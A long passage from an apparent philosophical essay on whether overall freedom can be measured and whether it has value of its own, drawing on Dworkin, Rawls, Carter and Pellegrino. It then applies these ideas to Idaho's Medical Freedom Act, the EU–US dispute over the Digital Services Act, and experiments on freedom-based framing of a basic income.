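A theorem by the economists Nicolas Gravel, Jean-François Laslier and Alain Trannoy leaves the same gap. It concerns societies that don't have enough of everything for everyone. According to Barberà and colleagues, it assumes that a set of options always offers more freedom than a smaller set inside it, and that merely reallocating options among people can't make everyone freer. It follows that the options can be given numerical weights so that one set offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when its total weight is at least as large. The assumptions guarantee that such weights exist but don't specify them.

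Garnett proposes a ranking based on three things: the value of what a person is free to do, the variety of those options, and their number. He includes the number because a liberal state has reasons not to rely wholly on its own views about what is valuable. Its views may be wrong, for example, and people may discover better ways of living if it leaves them room to experiment. The stronger these reasons are, the more the number should count. Garnett thinks philosophical argument could in principle settle how strong they are, but the argument would be about fallibility, progress and autonomy.

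A defender can say that a weighted measure of freedom still measures freedom, just as a price index still measures prices when statisticians give bread more weight than saffron. The defender is right that weights don't make freedom irrelevant, since a person with no options scores zero whatever the weights are. But statisticians get their weights from what people spend, whereas the weights for voting and driving come from a view about what matters in life. Published indices of freedom also have to weight one liberty against another.

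Schmidt also concludes that measuring overall freedom takes both quantitative and evaluative factors. He adds that even if we knew exactly how free each person was, we would still have to decide how to distribute freedom among them. He argues for a rule that combines maximising freedom with a concern for fairness, rather than one that simply maximises the total, makes everyone equally free, or makes sure that everyone has enough. On that view, a tax that increased total freedom might still be the wrong way to promote freedom.

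### One set inside another

Some option sets can be compared without weighting the options. If one set contains every option in another, plus more, it offers at least as much freedom on nearly all of these measures. Splitting an option into three doesn't change this, because the larger set also contains all three parts. The importance of each option doesn't matter either, as long as none has a negative weight.

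The exceptions come from people who think an extra option can be a burden, as Sugden's fourth job offer might be. In Ferreira and colleagues' survey, 15 per cent of participants thought a patient had more freedom when the terrible hospital was not on his list.

Suppose a woman lives alone beside a remote lake, and a law forbids her to swim in it for her own safety. She could previously swim or stay on the shore, and the law leaves her only the shore. She could already avoid drowning by staying out of the water, so the law adds no option, even though a minister could describe it as freeing her from that danger. If she drowns on Monday, she has no options on Tuesday, but on Monday every life she could lead under the law was also open to her without it. So the law makes her less free, and we can say this without deciding how much swimming matters. The comparison is this simple only if we leave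 out any warden who enforces the law, because he gains the power to pull her out of the water.

Ben likewise has the larger option set if the state gives him 1,000 in cash instead of the food and clothing he would have bought with it, unless the cash also removes some of his options. A landlord who knows that Ben has 1,000 might demand it as rent, but would have no use for a coat in Ben's size. Then neither option set contains the other, and comparing them again requires weights.

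Sen once assumed that one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if and only if it contains every option in the other. From this he proved that in a competitive market equilibrium nobody can become freer without someone else becoming less free. Barberà and colleagues don't object to the "if" but find the "only if" extremely strong. It implies that a millionaire doesn't have at least as much freedom as a beggar if the beggar can buy one kind of sweet that the millionaire's shops don't stock.

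Judged by containment, the tax makes Ann less free, because she loses some options and gains none, and makes Ben freer, because he gains some and loses none. Containment doesn't determine whether the tax increases or reduces their combined freedom.

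## Whether freedom has value of its own

A legislator who compares Ann's loss with Ben's gain will probably need some view about what their options are good for, such as keeping warm or seeing a dentist. According to step 5 of the objection, her terminal values are then warmth and health, which she has been calling freedom.

### Lexington Avenue

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument of this kind. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that nobody has a general right to liberty. He used a demanding definition, on which someone has a right to a liberty only if protecting it counts in favour of a decision even when doing so serves no other political aim and sets some other aim back. His example was Lexington Avenue in New York, where traffic may only go downtown. The rule restricts the liberty of a driver who wants to go uptown, but Dworkin thought it would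 be ridiculous for her to claim that the city had wronged her, and that the city needed no better justification than the general interest.

The argument has three steps:

- If people had a right to liberty as such, the general interest would not be enough to justify restricting it.
- The general interest is enough to justify making Lexington Avenue one-way.
- So people have no right to liberty as such.

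Dworkin thought that people have a right to speak freely. But a ban on political speech can't be worse than a traffic rule simply because it takes away more liberty, since most people drive far more often than they make political speeches. It must be worse because of why speech matters, or because of how the ban treats the people it silences. Dworkin thought the most basic right was the right to treatment as an equal, and that particular liberties deserve protection when taking them away would violate that right.

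Kymlicka reached a similar view by asking which interests a liberty serves. He argued that once we know these interests and how much they matter, we know how strongly to protect the liberty, and we learn nothing more from knowing that it also adds to a person's total freedom.

The libertarian philosopher Tibor Machan denied the second step of Dworkin's argument in his review of *Taking Rights Seriously* for *Reason*. He thought the government might have no right to run the traffic on Lexington Avenue, and that ideally it would not own roads at all. But a private owner could also make the road one-way, and Machan's objection would then no longer apply, even though the driver would be no freer to go uptown. His reply is about who may own a road, which is the kind of question that critics say decides these cases.

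### A right that nobody claims

Other philosophers have replied that Dworkin refuted a right nobody wants. Panichas, in *The Basic Right to Liberty*, agrees that there is no right to do whatever one pleases, and calls such a right a right to licence. Someone who wants to be first at a hot dog stand has no right to push to the front, and a woman who holds on to her pocketbook does not infringe the mugger's rights. But a person who says "I have a right to dress as I please" usually means that her clothes don't seriously affect anyone, that she doesn't owe it to anyone to wear a uniform, and that other people should therefore leave her alone.

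Panichas doesn't think this rescues the right to liberty, though, because other rights seem to provide all the protection. Suppose two people reach a ticket window together when only one ticket is left. Each may try to get it, and neither has to help the other, but neither may shove. They have a right to try only because people have a right not to be shoved and because everyone accepts the rule of first come, first served. Perhaps "the right to liberty" is only a name for what people may do once all their other rights are in place. If soldiers smash an opposition newspaper's presses, they violate the right of free expression, and it is unclear what we add by saying that they also violate the right to liberty.

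Panichas rejects this conclusion because he thinks people's ability to decide for themselves how to live deserves protection of its own, in addition to speech, worship and the other things on the usual lists. He proposes that the basic right to liberty is a right to the standing of someone whose voluntary choices can create new rights and duties. When Jack and Rose agree to look after a puppy on different days, each gains rights and duties because each respects the other as a person who can make such agreements.

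Panichas counts it as a strength of his proposal that this right does not imply any particular liberty or distribution of goods. Accepting the right would not help a minister decide whether to tax Ann or ban bicycles from the park. He therefore seems to hold that liberty deserves protection for its own sake but does not, by itself, settle which policies to adopt. If his position is coherent, step 5 does not follow from step 4.

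Dworkin's own definitions also allow someone to deny that there is a right to liberty and still treat liberty as a political aim. He called something a political aim if it counts in favour of decisions that advance it and against decisions that set it back. A right is a special kind of aim, which belongs to individuals and has force even when other aims suffer. Someone who treats liberty as an aim but not a right would say that the driver's lost route counts against the one-way rule, but that smoother traffic counts for more. We would expect the same answer from a person who values freedom for its own sake along with several other things. To refute it, Dworkin would have to show that the lost route counts against the rule only because of the inconvenience.

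Moore (2017), in *Liberty and the Constitution*, defends two rights to liberty that are weaker than the one Dworkin attacked. One is a right not to be coerced by a state that acts for improper reasons, especially paternalistic ones. The other is a right not to be coerced when the state has too little reason, whatever its motives. Neither right is absolute. The traffic restriction on Lexington Avenue does not violate the right against unjustified coercion, because easing traffic is a good reason for a small restriction, whereas the rule against blue shirts does violate it. A court would still have to decide how good a reason each restriction requires, and the standard would presumably differ between speech and driving. On this view, the state must justify a restriction because liberty is at stake, and other values determine how strong the justification must be.

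### Rawls and the most extensive liberty

John Rawls had more reason than almost anyone to give liberty as such a role in his theory, but he abandoned the attempt. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) holds that each person has an equal right to the most extensive total system of basic liberties that everyone else can have too, and that this principle takes priority over those about wealth and opportunity. The principle seems to require a legislature to find the arrangement that contains the most liberty and share it equally.

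H. L. A. Hart objected to Rawls in 1973 that liberties conflict, and that comparing their extent can't settle the conflicts. Rawls had used the example of a debate, in which people must wait their turn to speak because nobody could follow the argument if everyone spoke at will. Rawls thought these rules restricted liberty for the sake of a greater liberty. Hart replied that they remove the liberty to interrupt and secure a more *valuable* one, that of taking part in an intelligible discussion. The extent of the two liberties doesn't show that we should prefer the discussion. Nor does extent settle the conflict between a walker's liberty to cross a field and the owner's liberty to keep people out.

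Onora O'Neill added a few years later that there is no single largest set of liberties. The difficulty remains even if we agree on how finely to divide liberties. One village might let everybody walk wherever they like, including through other people's gardens, while another might let everybody keep strangers out of their own garden. Within each village, everybody has the same liberties. Neither village can add the other's liberty without giving up its own, and neither set contains the other. Aiming for the most extensive system therefore doesn't yet give a government a reason to choose either.

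In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) answered Hart by changing the principle. Each person now had an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme" of basic liberties, rather than to the most extensive total system. He listed these liberties as freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties and freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights covered by the rule of law. A liberty belongs on the list if citizens need it to develop and use their capacity for a sense of justice and their capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life good. The liberty to own a factory is not on the list because Rawls did not think everyone needs it for these purposes.

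Rawls still has to ask how much liberty people have, because they can have more or less of each liberty on his list, as Garnett argued about freedom of assembly. He can answer that people have enough of a liberty when they have as much of it as they need to use their two capacities. This fits the rest of his theory, but it again relies on something other than liberty to decide how much is enough.

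Critics of freedom as a guide to policy can fairly cite this episode in support of step 4, but it gives less support to step 5. *On the Relationship Between Freedom and Justice* (Liedtke, 2025) quotes a passage in which Rawls rejected the idea that liberty as such has "a preeminent value" and is the main or only end of justice. Liberty as such could still have some value. Rawls also accepted a general presumption against restricting what people do without a sufficient reason. He thought this presumption was too weak to give any particular liberty priority, but even a weak presumption would be odd if liberty as such did not matter at all.

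Rawls dropped liberty as such from his theory, and Liedtke considers two ways of putting it back. One is to add a single right to a certain amount of overall freedom alongside a liberal theory's other rights, and the other is to use overall freedom to judge the whole system of rights. He thinks that only the first is feasible, and that it would not lead to a fundamentally different society from the one Rawls described.

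### Valuing options without knowing which

In an interview with Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Ian Carter partly agrees with Dworkin and Kymlicka. He accepts that if we measure a person's freedom by how valuable her options are, talk about her overall freedom is redundant, because we could talk about the value of each option instead. But he argues that they drew the wrong conclusion because they considered only measures of that kind. If freedom has value as such, we also need to know how much of it she has, measured without regard to what each option is worth.

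This is the non-specific value that Carter hopes his physical measure will capture. The freedom to see a dentist also has *specific* value, because seeing a dentist is good for Ben's teeth. Carter accepts that both kinds of value matter, but objects to measures that mix them without making the difference clear.

One argument for non-specific value comes from ignorance. Suppose there are twenty careers, and exactly one of them would suit a girl called Clara extremely well. A life in that career would be worth 10 to her, and a life in any other would be worth 4. Nobody knows which career it is, and each is equally likely. If the government leaves *k* careers open to her, and she will find the right one if it is among them, the expected value of her life is:

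- (*k*/20) × 10 + (1 − *k*/20) × 4 = 4 + 0.3*k*

With all twenty careers open, the value is 10; with ten it is 7, and with only one it is 4.3. Each additional career adds 0.3, whichever career it is. Somebody who knew nothing about the merits of any career would have a good reason to count how many are open, though critics say such a count is useless without weights.

But the argument works only if the government doesn't know which career suits Clara. If it learned that nursing does, closing the other nineteen would no longer harm her. So in this example freedom is valuable as a means to a good life, even though we can't say which option will provide it. Carter could answer that governments never have this knowledge about millions of people, and that a legislator who treats freedom as an end will make fewer mistakes than one who tries to guess what everyone needs. That is a strong practical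 argument, but it doesn't make freedom a terminal value.

Carter's other argument is that freedom is part of something we value for its own sake, such as being an agent. A part differs from a means in the way that the slow movement of a good concert differs from the violin practice that led to it. On this view, being able to do otherwise is part of running one's own life, so we can't run our own lives without it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that freedom is valuable for its own sake, offers one explanation. Someone who picks one career out of ten has also turned down nine, so she is responsible for more of how her life turned out than someone who took the only career available.

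Kymlicka replied that if choosing were valuable for its own sake, we should want to do more of it. A man who has married twenty times has made more marriage choices than a man who stayed happily with his first wife, but that doesn't make his life better. Carter answers by separating choosing from having a choice. The happily married man may have had twenty choices too, if he could have left at any time. Being able to leave may be good for him, even though leaving would have been a mistake.

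### Clara becomes a nurse

We can test whether people value having choices by imagining someone left with only the option she would have chosen anyway. Suppose Clara has thought carefully about the twenty careers open to her and is going to choose nursing. The day before she applies, the government closes the other nineteen to her. She becomes a nurse, and she is as good at the job and as happy in it as she would have been otherwise. Has she lost anything?

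Many people would say that she has, but their reasons may have nothing to do with the value of freedom itself. She might have changed her mind at forty, so suppose that she never would have. The government insulted her by making the decision for her, so suppose instead that a clerk closed the careers by accidentally putting her form in the wrong tray. She might resent being stuck, so suppose that she never finds out. She sends off her application the next day, believing that she could still become a teacher or a baker.

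In this last version, Clara still makes up her own mind. She compares careers, rejects nineteen for good reasons, and gets the one she wants. She seems to have lost nothing if we valued her deciding for herself, but she has lost nineteen options if we valued her actually having them. Someone who values freedom for its own sake, in the sense most definitions give it, should say that the clerk's mistake made Clara's life slightly worse. Some people do think so. Others will find that their sense of loss weakened with each change to the story, and they probably value freedom mainly for the things we removed.

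Pellegrino's *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (2014) uses a similar case. Vasilij and Rose are both contented Communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where being a Communist is his only option. Rose lives in New York and could have done nine other things, none of which has any value. Most people would say that Rose's life is better. Since the two lives contain the same valuable activity and differ only in how free they are, freedom itself seems to make the difference. But readers may find it hard to forget what would have happened to Vasilij if he had changed his mind, so their judgment about this case is weaker evidence than their judgment about Clara.

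### The pianist, the violinist and the idler

Pellegrino presents this argument to reject it. He thinks the claim that freedom has value independently of what people are free to do leads to absurd results, and gives three more lives to show it. Ludwig's family put him in front of a piano before he understood what it was, and he became a superb pianist without ever choosing to. Franz, the son of poor peasants, came to the violin late, chose it freely, and became an acclaimed performer, though less gifted than Ludwig. Wolfgang moved freely from one bizarre enterprise to another, failed at all of them, and now leads a pointless life. If we rank these lives by freedom, Franz and Wolfgang tie and Ludwig comes last. Pellegrino thinks Franz should come first, then Ludwig, then Wolfgang.

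He then argues that this problem is general. Suppose *c* is a valuable option and all other options are trivial, meaning neither good nor bad. A pair of options that includes *c* offers no more freedom than a pair of trivial options, so a ranking by freedom alone ignores the value of *c*. He calls this the greediness objection. His other objection is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In Pellegrino's liberal version, for any set that includes a valuable option, some larger set of only trivial options is better overall because it contains so much more freedom.

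Carter can easily answer the greediness objection because he does not hold that only freedom counts. The table compares three ways of valuing a set of *n* options. The first counts only freedom, at 1 point per option. The second adds 10 points if the set includes *c*. The third also adds 10 points for *c* but values freedom at 5 × (1 − 1/*n*), which rises with each added option but never reaches 5.

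| Set of options | Freedom only | 10 for *c*, plus *n* | 10 for *c*, plus 5 × (1 − 1/*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* alone | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| *c* and one trivial option | 2 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Two trivial options | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| *c* and nine trivial options | 10 | 20 | 14.5 |
| Thirty trivial options | 30 | 30 | 4.8 |

Once *c* has some value, a pair that includes it ranks above a pair that doesn't. The repugnant conclusion remains in the middle column, where thirty trivial options rank above everything else. It disappears from the last column, because no number of trivial options can make up for losing *c*. More freedom is still always better in that column, and Rose still scores higher than Vasilij, 14.5 to 10.

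This answer requires somebody to decide that freedom is worth at most 5 when *c* is worth 10, and that limit can't be derived from freedom itself. But anyone with more than one terminal value has to make such comparisons, including a person who values both friendship and knowledge. Pellegrino's objections seem to work only against the view that each extra option is worth as much as the one before, and Carter can claim that more freedom is more valuable without holding that view.

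Pellegrino's remaining point is harder to answer. He thinks Wolfgang's freedom made his life worse. A man who freely wastes his life seems to have done worse than one who never had a chance. Yet if we add up values, however carefully, Wolfgang's freedom still counts as a good. Pellegrino compares this with the pleasure a cruel man takes in doing wrong. Pleasure is usually good, but here it seems to make things worse rather than add a small good to a large evil.

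Pellegrino concludes that freedom has no value of its own but affects the value of other things, much as a silly joke between friends may be worthless in itself but improve the friendship. Having alternatives can make a good choice more valuable and a bad choice worse. Freedom would then multiply the value of what people do instead of adding to it, so it gives Wolfgang no value because what he does is worthless. Pellegrino is less clear about people with no alternatives. In one of his rankings, a single valuable option is better than any number of trivial ones, while in another it is no better. The first ranking fits his examples better, since he does not think that Ludwig's piano playing is worthless.

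According to Pellegrino, Carter gives a condition of this sort constitutive value, the value of a part. Pellegrino thinks something can be a condition of value without being a valuable part, as a frame might improve a painting without being worth looking at. A legislator may not need to know who is right, because both views imply that if nursing is worth doing, it is better for Clara to have other careers open to her, even though she will never take them up. They disagree about a person whose options are all trivial, because only Carter's view gives a reason to want her to have more of them. So even if Pellegrino is right and freedom is not strictly a terminal value, other values do not replace it.

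### Equality, welfare and justice

If disputes about what a value requires meant that it was not terminal, equality would not be terminal either, since it is at least as easy to redescribe as freedom. A tax can treat people equally by taking the same amount from everyone, by taking the same percentage, or perhaps by taking more from the rich so that everyone makes an equal sacrifice.

Dworkin mentions two ways a community might understand equality as a goal. It might aim to ensure that nobody has more than twice the wealth of anyone else, or that no racial group is much worse off than the others. Suppose a country has four citizens, two in a Green group and two in a Blue group. The table shows their wealth under two policies.

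| Policy | Green group | Blue group | Highest ÷ lowest | Group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 40 | 10 and 40 | 4 | 25 and 25 |
| B | 12 and 12 | 20 and 20 | 1.67 | 12 and 20 |

Policy B meets the standard for individuals, and policy A meets the standard for groups. Both can truthfully be called the more equal policy, so we can't choose between them just by asking which is more equal.

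The legal scholar Peter Westen went further in his 1982 article "The Empty Idea of Equality". He started from the old principle that we should treat like cases alike. No two people are alike in every way, so before we can apply the principle, we need a rule about who deserves what to determine which likenesses matter. But once we have that rule, Westen argued, we can simply follow it and treat people as they should be treated, without mentioning equality. His argument has nearly the same form as the objection to freedom, because we can't apply equality without other values, and it then seems to add nothing to them.

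There is a good reply to Westen. Suppose two boys break a window together and both deserve to lose a week's pocket money, but their father punishes only the older boy. The older boy got what he deserved, so under the rule about broken windows he has nothing to complain about on his own behalf. He will still complain that he was treated worse than his brother, and he seems to have a point. We needed another standard to know that the boys were alike, but that standard doesn't fully explain what went wrong.

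Justice has the same difficulty. "Give each person what is due to them" doesn't help a judge until she knows what is due, yet few people conclude that justice doesn't matter for its own sake. One could apply Westen's reasoning everywhere and give up freedom, equality and justice together, but then the objection would no longer be specific to freedom. If instead a value can depend on something else to settle what it requires and still matter for its own sake, step 5 fails as a general rule.

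Welfare is a less convincing comparison for freedom than equality or justice, which also have to get some of their content from elsewhere. People disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in things like health and friendship. But the critic can answer, as with the hedonist, that welfare is merely hard to measure, while freedom gets its weights from other values.

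### Vague or redundant

Step 5 conflates two defects, vagueness and redundancy. A value is *vague* if it is often indeterminate which of two policies serves it better. A value is *redundant* if it never makes a difference once we have taken every other value into account, so that two policies that serve all the others equally well must be equally good. To show that freedom is not a terminal value, the argument would have to show that it is redundant, but Steps 1 to 4 show at most that it is vague.

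A value can be vague without being redundant. Beauty is very vague, but a town choosing between a beautiful bridge and an ugly one that is equally safe, cheap and useful would have a reason to build the beautiful one.

Freedom is not redundant either, although critics may answer that it is different because other values supply the weights on a person's options. Suppose we weight Clara's careers by how worthwhile each would be for her, with nursing at 10, teaching at 8 and baking at 6. If all three are open, her options have a total weight of 24. If only nursing is open, the total is 10. She becomes a nurse in both cases, so the work she does is worth 10 either way, and someone who cared only about how worthwhile it is would be indifferent between the two. Anyone who also cares about the other 14 cares about her having options she will never use, and the weights do not explain why.

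Carter would object that a weighted total doesn't measure freedom as such, and that we could drop the total and speak separately of the freedom to teach and the freedom to bake. That may be right, but it shows only that we don't need the total. If it matters that Clara is free to teach even though she never will, then freedom matters in a way that the value of teaching can't explain on its own.

Even if a legislator has to consult other values about every law, and not only when choosing how to measure freedom, freedom would be redundant only if considering it never changed her decision.

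So the dispute about step 5 depends on cases like Clara's, in which everything else is equal. A critic can admit that something is missing when she has only one career open to her, but call it something other than freedom, such as autonomy. If autonomy consists in making up her own mind, Clara could have it with only one career open, and the critic has found a different value that explains our reaction. But if autonomy requires that other careers really be open to her, it includes the freedom that the critic wanted it to replace.

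## Freedom in political argument and public policy

In March 2025 the governor of Idaho, Brad Little, vetoed a bill that its supporters called "medical freedom". The state already banned Covid vaccine requirements, and the bill would have extended the ban to all medical requirements, including those in schools. In a letter quoted by Brown (2025), Little wrote that medical freedom is an Idaho value but that this bill "removes parents' freedom to ensure their children stay healthy at school", because it jeopardized schools' ability to send home a child with measles or flu. He also called the bill's name "a total misnomer", according to East Idaho News' *Gov. Little boasts ‘medical freedom’ in Idaho*. The state's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, urged legislators to override the veto. In *Statement on the Medical Freedom Act Veto*, he said that pandemic lockdowns and mandates had "crushed our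 freedoms".

Both men are Republicans, and neither needed an unusual definition of freedom. Little was thinking of the freedom of parents, and Labrador of the freedom of people the government had ordered to wear masks or get vaccinated.

### The Idaho Medical Freedom Act

Legislators rewrote the bill instead of overriding the veto. Little signed the new version about a week later, and KIVI's *New "medical freedom" bill signed into law by Gov. Little* reports that the rewrite added provisions to help schools keep sick children away. The Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Medical Freedom Act* forbids a business to refuse someone service because that person "has or has not received or used a medical intervention". Most employers may not require an intervention for a job, and most public bodies may not require one for a licence, a benefit or bus travel.

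Little had vetoed a related bill in 2022 that would have stopped most businesses from requiring the Covid vaccine. East Idaho News' *Little vetoes bill banning business vaccine requirements* quotes him as saying he was "a lifelong advocate of limited government" and reports his objection that the bill interfered with the private sector. He signed a similar bill a year later, according to Idaho Reports (2025). Over three years, he defended business owners against a ban on vaccine requirements, approved such a ban, defended parents against a wider one, and then approved most of it.

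Using MacCallum's three places, we can complete each claim.

| Claim | Person | Obstacle | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the Act | A warehouse worker | Her employer's vaccine rule | Keeping her job unvaccinated |
| Against it, 2022 | A business owner | The state | Choosing whom to hire and on what terms |
| Against it, 2025 | A parent | Contagious classmates | Keeping a child healthy at school |

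All three can be true, but the Act also has effects that its title doesn't suggest. It forbids employers to offer different pay or benefits to vaccinated and unvaccinated staff. A worker who would have liked a bonus for having a flu vaccine can no longer accept one, although nobody was forcing her to. A man with a transplanted kidney might want to eat at a restaurant that requires its cooks to be vaccinated, but the Act forbids the owner to require this. To protect people from a condition that others attach to a bargain, the law forbids the bargain even to people who want it.

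Some of the disagreement about the Act is over what it does. Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho's newest laws in 2025* (2025) says the Act prevents business owners from refusing service to actively sick customers, but a supporter quoted by Idaho Reports said owners can still ask people to leave. The answer may depend largely on the meaning of "medical intervention", which Healthbeat's *Idaho's Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025) says covers any procedure, drug, device or action used to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. If staying at home is an action that prevents disease, a shop that turns away a coughing customer might be breaking the law. Lawyers can settle that question without a theory of freedom, and until they do, nobody can say exactly what freedom the Act gives or takes away.

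Healthbeat's commentary argues against the Act by citing *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, the 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. According to the commentary, the court held that individual liberty does not include a right to expose others to harm. On this moralised definition, a man who must be vaccinated during an epidemic loses no liberty. That may be a good rule for judges, but they must still decide how much risk to others counts as harm, since even someone who boards a bus with a cold exposes the other passengers to some risk.

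Whether an infection reduces anyone's freedom also depends on how we define freedom. If we count only obstacles for which somebody is morally responsible, we need to know whether the parents of a child with measles should have realised that she was ill. If freedom is ability, a classmate who cannot safely go to school is less free, whether or not anyone is to blame.

In June 2026, Florida's campaign to end school vaccine requirements seemed to have failed (Sheridan, 2026, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*). Two months later, the state health department proposed dropping the requirements for the hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib and pneumococcal vaccines (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). Advocates for cancer patients were among those who objected (Cassels, 2026, *Cancer advocates join physician groups to defend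 Florida vaccine mandates*). A child having chemotherapy usually cannot have the chickenpox vaccine, so she depends on her classmates having had it. Dropping the requirement would let children attend school when their parents refuse the vaccine, which may in practice prevent her from attending.

Campaigners for medical freedom tend to cite the principle in its most general form. Health Freedom Defense Fund's *The Medical Freedom Act Movement Is Expanding Nationwide* (2026) counts more than a dozen states with bills similar to Idaho's, and cites a poll, which the group helped to commission, in which 88 per cent of respondents supported a right to refuse medical treatment. Many people who want schools to require vaccines could agree with that and still think that a parent who refuses may have to teach her child at home. The poll is therefore weak evidence of how many people support the Act,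 which concerns what others may do in response to a refusal.

### Free speech and European internet law

The United States and the European Union both say they are defending free speech in their dispute about the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large internet platforms to deal with illegal content. In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners who censor Americans, and described free speech as "among the most cherished rights we enjoy as Americans" (Rubio, 2025, *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*). That December the State Department barred five people from the country, accusing them of having led efforts to make American platforms suppress "American viewpoints they oppose" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *State Department imposes visa sanctions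 for alleged censorship*). One of the five was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped design the Act.

The European Commission (2025) replied the next day that "Freedom of expression is a fundamental right in Europe", and that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market. Human Rights Watch's *Trump's Selective War on Censorship* (2026) argues that it is wrong to call the European rules censorship wholesale, because they also require platforms to identify and reduce risks to free expression, though it accepts that some criticisms of the rules are legitimate. It also accuses the US government of punishing speech at home and of threatening to refuse visas to researchers and fact checkers.

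| Claim | Person | Obstacle | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | An American with unpopular opinions | European officials, acting through the platforms | Posting them where others can read them |
| Defenders of the EU rules | A woman whom other users threaten | The threats, and a platform that ignores them | Taking part in an online discussion |
| Critics of the visa bans | A European researcher | US border officials | Travelling to a conference in Boston |

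People are most likely to challenge the second row. As with the old man and the bicycles, someone who counts only physical prevention will say that the threats did not stop her, but by that standard a fine does not silence the American either.

Spain's foreign ministry used weaker wording in a statement quoted by China Daily, which praised a safe digital space "free from illegal content and disinformation". The phrase does not specify what anybody will be able to do once the disinformation has gone. One could add, for example, that voters will be able to find out when the polls open. Without such an addition, it is a claim about the quality of what people read.

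Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, made a better argument when he said that the EU had adopted the Digital Services Act democratically. On the republican definition, a law that citizens control does not dominate them, so a German whose post a platform removes under the Act may be no less free than before. Rubio's complaint is strongest when applied to Americans, because they have no vote in European elections. According to Time's *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media ‘Censorship’*, he objected to foreign officials who demand that American platforms adopt global moderation policies. Such a policy would subject Americans to rules made by people they cannot vote out. But Europeans cannot vote out the managers of American platforms either. A rule that applied only to users in Europe would answer Rubio's complaint and leave Europeans in control of the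 law that governs them.

Some internet policies are much easier to judge. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that during this year's protests and the American and Israeli strikes that followed, Iran imposed the longest nationwide shutdown that the campaign group Freedom House has recorded in its annual survey of the internet. Millions of people could not write to their families, read the news, or run a business online, though an official could say that the shutdown freed the police to work without people filming them. We can tell that the shutdown made Iranians less free without knowing how much writing to family should count against reading the news.

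### What voters hear

If people can describe almost any policy as expanding freedom, campaigners might be able to win support for almost any policy by describing it that way. Several experiments have tested this, mostly on Americans and mostly with policies that conservatives dislike.

Thomas, Walton and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating welfare-related prejudice and partisanship among U.S. conservatives with moral reframing*, studied support for a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every citizen. In three online experiments with about 1,900 American adults, describing the payment as advancing financial freedom raised support among conservatives by *d* = 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.46). *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the scores follow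 a bell curve, a randomly chosen conservative from the freedom group would be more favourable than one from the comparison group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the description had no effect.

An earlier version of the work, *Narratives of freedom reduce conservative opposition to a universal basic income policy*, adds that the details of the policy were not enough to win support from both sides, and that its convenience samples may not resemble the population. *The Meaning of Money Matters*, by Thomas, Otis and colleagues, reports a preliminary study of 628 adults that compared two ways of recommending a universal basic income. One group read that it would promote autonomy and get the government out of Americans' decisions, and another read that it would give people financial stability and protect them if they lost their jobs. The first description moved conservatives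 from opposing the policy to supporting it, while the second made no significant difference. Liberals supported the policy whichever description they read.

Yet a description that sounds rather similar had almost no effect. Yeung (2022), in *Can Conservatives Be Persuaded?*, surveyed 2,530 American adults about a basic income in September 2021. All of them read the same neutral summary. One group also read that the policy would "limit government" by replacing some programmes for the poor, and so reduce bureaucracy. A different group read that it would create a level playing field and make people more self-reliant. Participants then rated the policy from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly in favour). The conservatives' average ratings were:

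- neutral summary only: 1.28
- with the level playing field: 1.36
- with limited government: 1.39

The limited-government text had an effect of roughly (1.39 − 1.28)/1.62 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations, using a standard deviation of about 1.62. With about 200 conservatives in each group, the data are consistent with effects from about −0.13 to 0.26. That range lies just below the range Thomas and Walton's team reported, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Nearly half the conservatives in Yeung's study said they worried that people would stop working, whichever text they had read.

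The two teams recruited different people and identified conservatives in different ways, so we cannot put the difference down to wording alone. Yeung's text mentioned shrinking the government but never used the word "freedom" or specified who would then be able to do what. The "financial freedom" text in the preliminary study filled all three of MacCallum's places, with Americans as the people, the government as the obstacle, and making their own decisions as the action. Perhaps conservatives responded to being told what a person would gain, or perhaps they just like the word. Researchers could test these explanations by using the word with and without the other details.

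FrameWorks Institute's *Claiming Contested Values* (2026) suggests that the word "freedom" can also work against the person who uses it. FrameWorks, which advises progressive organisations on how to present their causes, interviewed 45 Americans about values in April 2024, 15 of them about freedom. It then ran three survey experiments in which some participants read a message and others read nothing, and judged each message by whether it moved people towards views that progressives want to encourage.

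Most of the people interviewed about freedom thought of an individual doing as she likes and of the government getting in her way. Many also thought that one person's freedom reduces another's, which is close to what Steiner argued in his refrigerator example. When the interviewers mentioned "freedom from domination", people tended to think of a bully or a dictator, and seldom of an economic system.

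FrameWorks then tested three versions of freedom:

- freedom to thrive, or to live well and develop one's abilities
- freedom from domination, or not living at the whim of others
- freedom as liberty, which used the word without qualification and explained that laws and institutions make personal liberties possible

In the early tests, Republican participants who read messages about freedom became more likely to agree that the economy works best when left alone, that anyone who works hard can succeed, and that the government should do little to meet people's needs. They also became more likely to blame Black families and culture for the racism that Black communities face. This happened with several versions of freedom and on several issues. When the researchers rewrote a message about the political system to stress that people had designed it and could change it by law, the first two effects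 disappeared. Participants became more likely to see racism as a systemic problem and to support political and economic change.

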